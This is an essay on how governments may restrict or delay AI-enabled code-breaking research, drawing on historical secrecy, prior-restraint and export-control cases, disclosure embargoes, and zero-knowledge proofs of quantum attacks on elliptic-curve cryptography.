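A government can warn the operators of critical systems, and its intelligence agencies may know what rivals have already found. In a democracy, it also answers to voters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in December that who sees code-breaking research and when was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make".

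*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report of 6 December, cites two unnamed sources who said the NSA was considering three measures: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography research, limits on customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in ciphers, and a first look for the agency at any significant finding. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal rules, or who would enforce them.

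The NSA has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. It can exploit an unpublished weakness for as long as foreign governments keep using the weak system. Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists* describes an earlier abuse of trust. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the NSA designed a random number generator with a hidden way to copy users' encryption keys. NIST approved it in 2006, and a panel NIST later commissioned found that the institute had deferred too much to the agency.

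The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal the software flaws it finds. Soghoian argues that the process leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help make these decisions, which would be sensible whoever made the discovery.

Oversight is difficult when the public doesn't know what the government is doing. VandeHei compares the NSA's dealings with AI companies to "a secret regulatory regime". According to Constantin's summary of VandeHei's report, the agency reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

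A single government also can't bind researchers in other countries. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. One of the sources in Geo News said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a pause of that length gives up most of the American lead in this field. The pause also keeps the companies from checking older ciphers while people are worried about them.

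The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work. This has nearly happened before. In January 1987 the US Army had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by three Israeli researchers, who had already presented the invention at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days.

The NSA has also tried a milder form of review. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors were free to refuse them or not to submit at all. One member of the group, George Davida, opposed even this voluntary review.

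A case from 1989 shows the limits of voluntary review. Xerox sent the NSA a paper by the Xerox researcher Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed. A reviewer then passed the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The proposals of 2026 would go much further than voluntary review, covering who may do the research and what customers may ask a model, as well as what researchers publish.

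### What US law can compel

The US government can restrict what people publish if they have agreed to restrictions. Employees and contractors with access to secrets sign agreements to submit their writing for review, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced one against a former CIA officer. A clearance requirement for AI researchers would probably come with a similar agreement, which would let the government review their writing as well as screen them. The government can also attach conditions to its contracts and grants and issue secrecy orders on patent applications.

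The government's power over a private researcher who has signed no agreement is much less clear. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. To stop a private paper, they would probably need a court order blocking its publication, known as a prior restraint. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

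The government did win a temporary order of this kind in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In March a federal judge blocked the article, reasoning that wrongly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war.

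The order lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published in November. No appeals court ruled on the order, so the case is weak support for a similar order today. The order also relied on a law about nuclear weapons, and Congress has passed no equivalent for cryptography or AI.

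Export controls are another possible tool. The Dutch government used them in 2012, when it told Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his H5N1 bird flu paper to *Science*, an American journal. Fouchier objected but applied, and the government granted the licence in late April, about two months before the paper appeared. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed it, because his employer had already received the licence and no longer had a stake in the case.

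US export rules largely exempt information that is already public and research that its authors are free to publish. An AI company that agrees to withhold a method for security reasons may lose this exemption. It might then need a licence to share the method with a foreign employee, even inside the US.

Courts have not settled how far export rules can restrict publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to post encryption code online. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rule, and no final decision followed.

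The pauses of 2026 won't settle the question either, because the companies agreed to a request and there is no order for a judge to review. Someone would first have to refuse such a request, and a company that depends on the government for contracts and permits is unlikely to do so.

### What early notice is worth

Whoever sets the date also decides who hears first, and hearing first can be worth a lot of money. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the older methods that quantum computers threaten. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported that bitcoin's price hit a two-year low after the NSA's warning of 2 December. Anyone who knew about the warning a day earlier could have bet against bitcoin, though there is no evidence that anybody did.

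A similar suspicion arose over the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. Google's researchers told Intel about them in June 2017. That November, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, sold all the shares he could while still holding the minimum the company required. Intel said the sale was unrelated to the flaws, but a rule against trading during the embargo would have prevented the suspicion.

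Early notice also gives large companies an advantage over small ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a few big customers, some of them Chinese, about the flaws before it told the US government. Smaller cloud companies learned of them when the public did and started their repairs months after their larger rivals. In December 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that his company had been briefed. According to Soghoian, Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected, which was clearer than anything NIST had told the public.

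Some inequality is unavoidable, because telling everyone at once is the same as publishing. But the organiser of an embargo can choose members of the notified group by what they can protect and publish the criteria in advance, as the Linux distributors' list does. The organiser can also forbid members to trade on the information, record when each one learned of the finding, and release that record when the embargo ends. Hospitals and small firms that can't repair anything themselves could at least have a trade body in the group to prepare instructions for them.

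### Proving a result without revealing it

People outside the notified group would find a delay easier to accept if they could check that the finding was real. Google's quantum team made this possible in March 2026 by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why.

Babbush and colleagues found a more efficient way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography. They estimate that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, about a twentieth of earlier estimates. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, recounts that he made the main improvement about a year before and met objections when he wanted to publish it. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise that would let defenders learn how large a quantum computer they had to worry about without giving attackers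 the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the machine. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, add that Google spoke to the US government first.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains zero-knowledge proofs with an example. Suppose a program adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. Special software can produce a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but it doesn't reveal whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

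In Google's version, the secret input is a circuit for the part of the attack that takes the most computation. The program runs the circuit on 9,024 random test cases, stops if any answer is wrong, and counts the qubits and operations it uses. The proof shows that some circuit passed every test within the announced limits. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing. The tests could miss rarer errors, but the attack can tolerate them.

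The proof is only as reliable as the software behind it. Two weeks after the announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a proof that passed Google's check. Bugs in Google's program let the firm keep the most resource-intensive operations out of the count, so its fake circuit appeared to use none. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific result still held.

Google withheld its circuits, but Schrottenloher (2026), a researcher in France, ended the secrecy about two months later by publishing his own. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* presents circuits that need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5 to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. Schrottenloher followed the field's usual practice of making results reproducible and left the argument about secrecy aside.

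Gidney had expected this, because one of the team's earlier papers already contained the main idea. He also thinks that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, confirms that an answer exists, and shows a violent attacker whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly." That seems right for an attack that needs a machine nobody has built, but it wouldn't follow for an attack that works on today's computers.

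Anthropic and OpenAI could use a similar proof for the weaknesses they are withholding. If they can run an attack, the simplest demonstration is to recover a secret key that outsiders generated for the test. If the attack takes too much computing power to run, they could give a zero-knowledge proof that it works on a smaller version of the cipher. Either would show the danger is real without revealing the method, but would also disclose which system is weak. Rivals would then know where to look, and organisations still using that system would know what to replace first.
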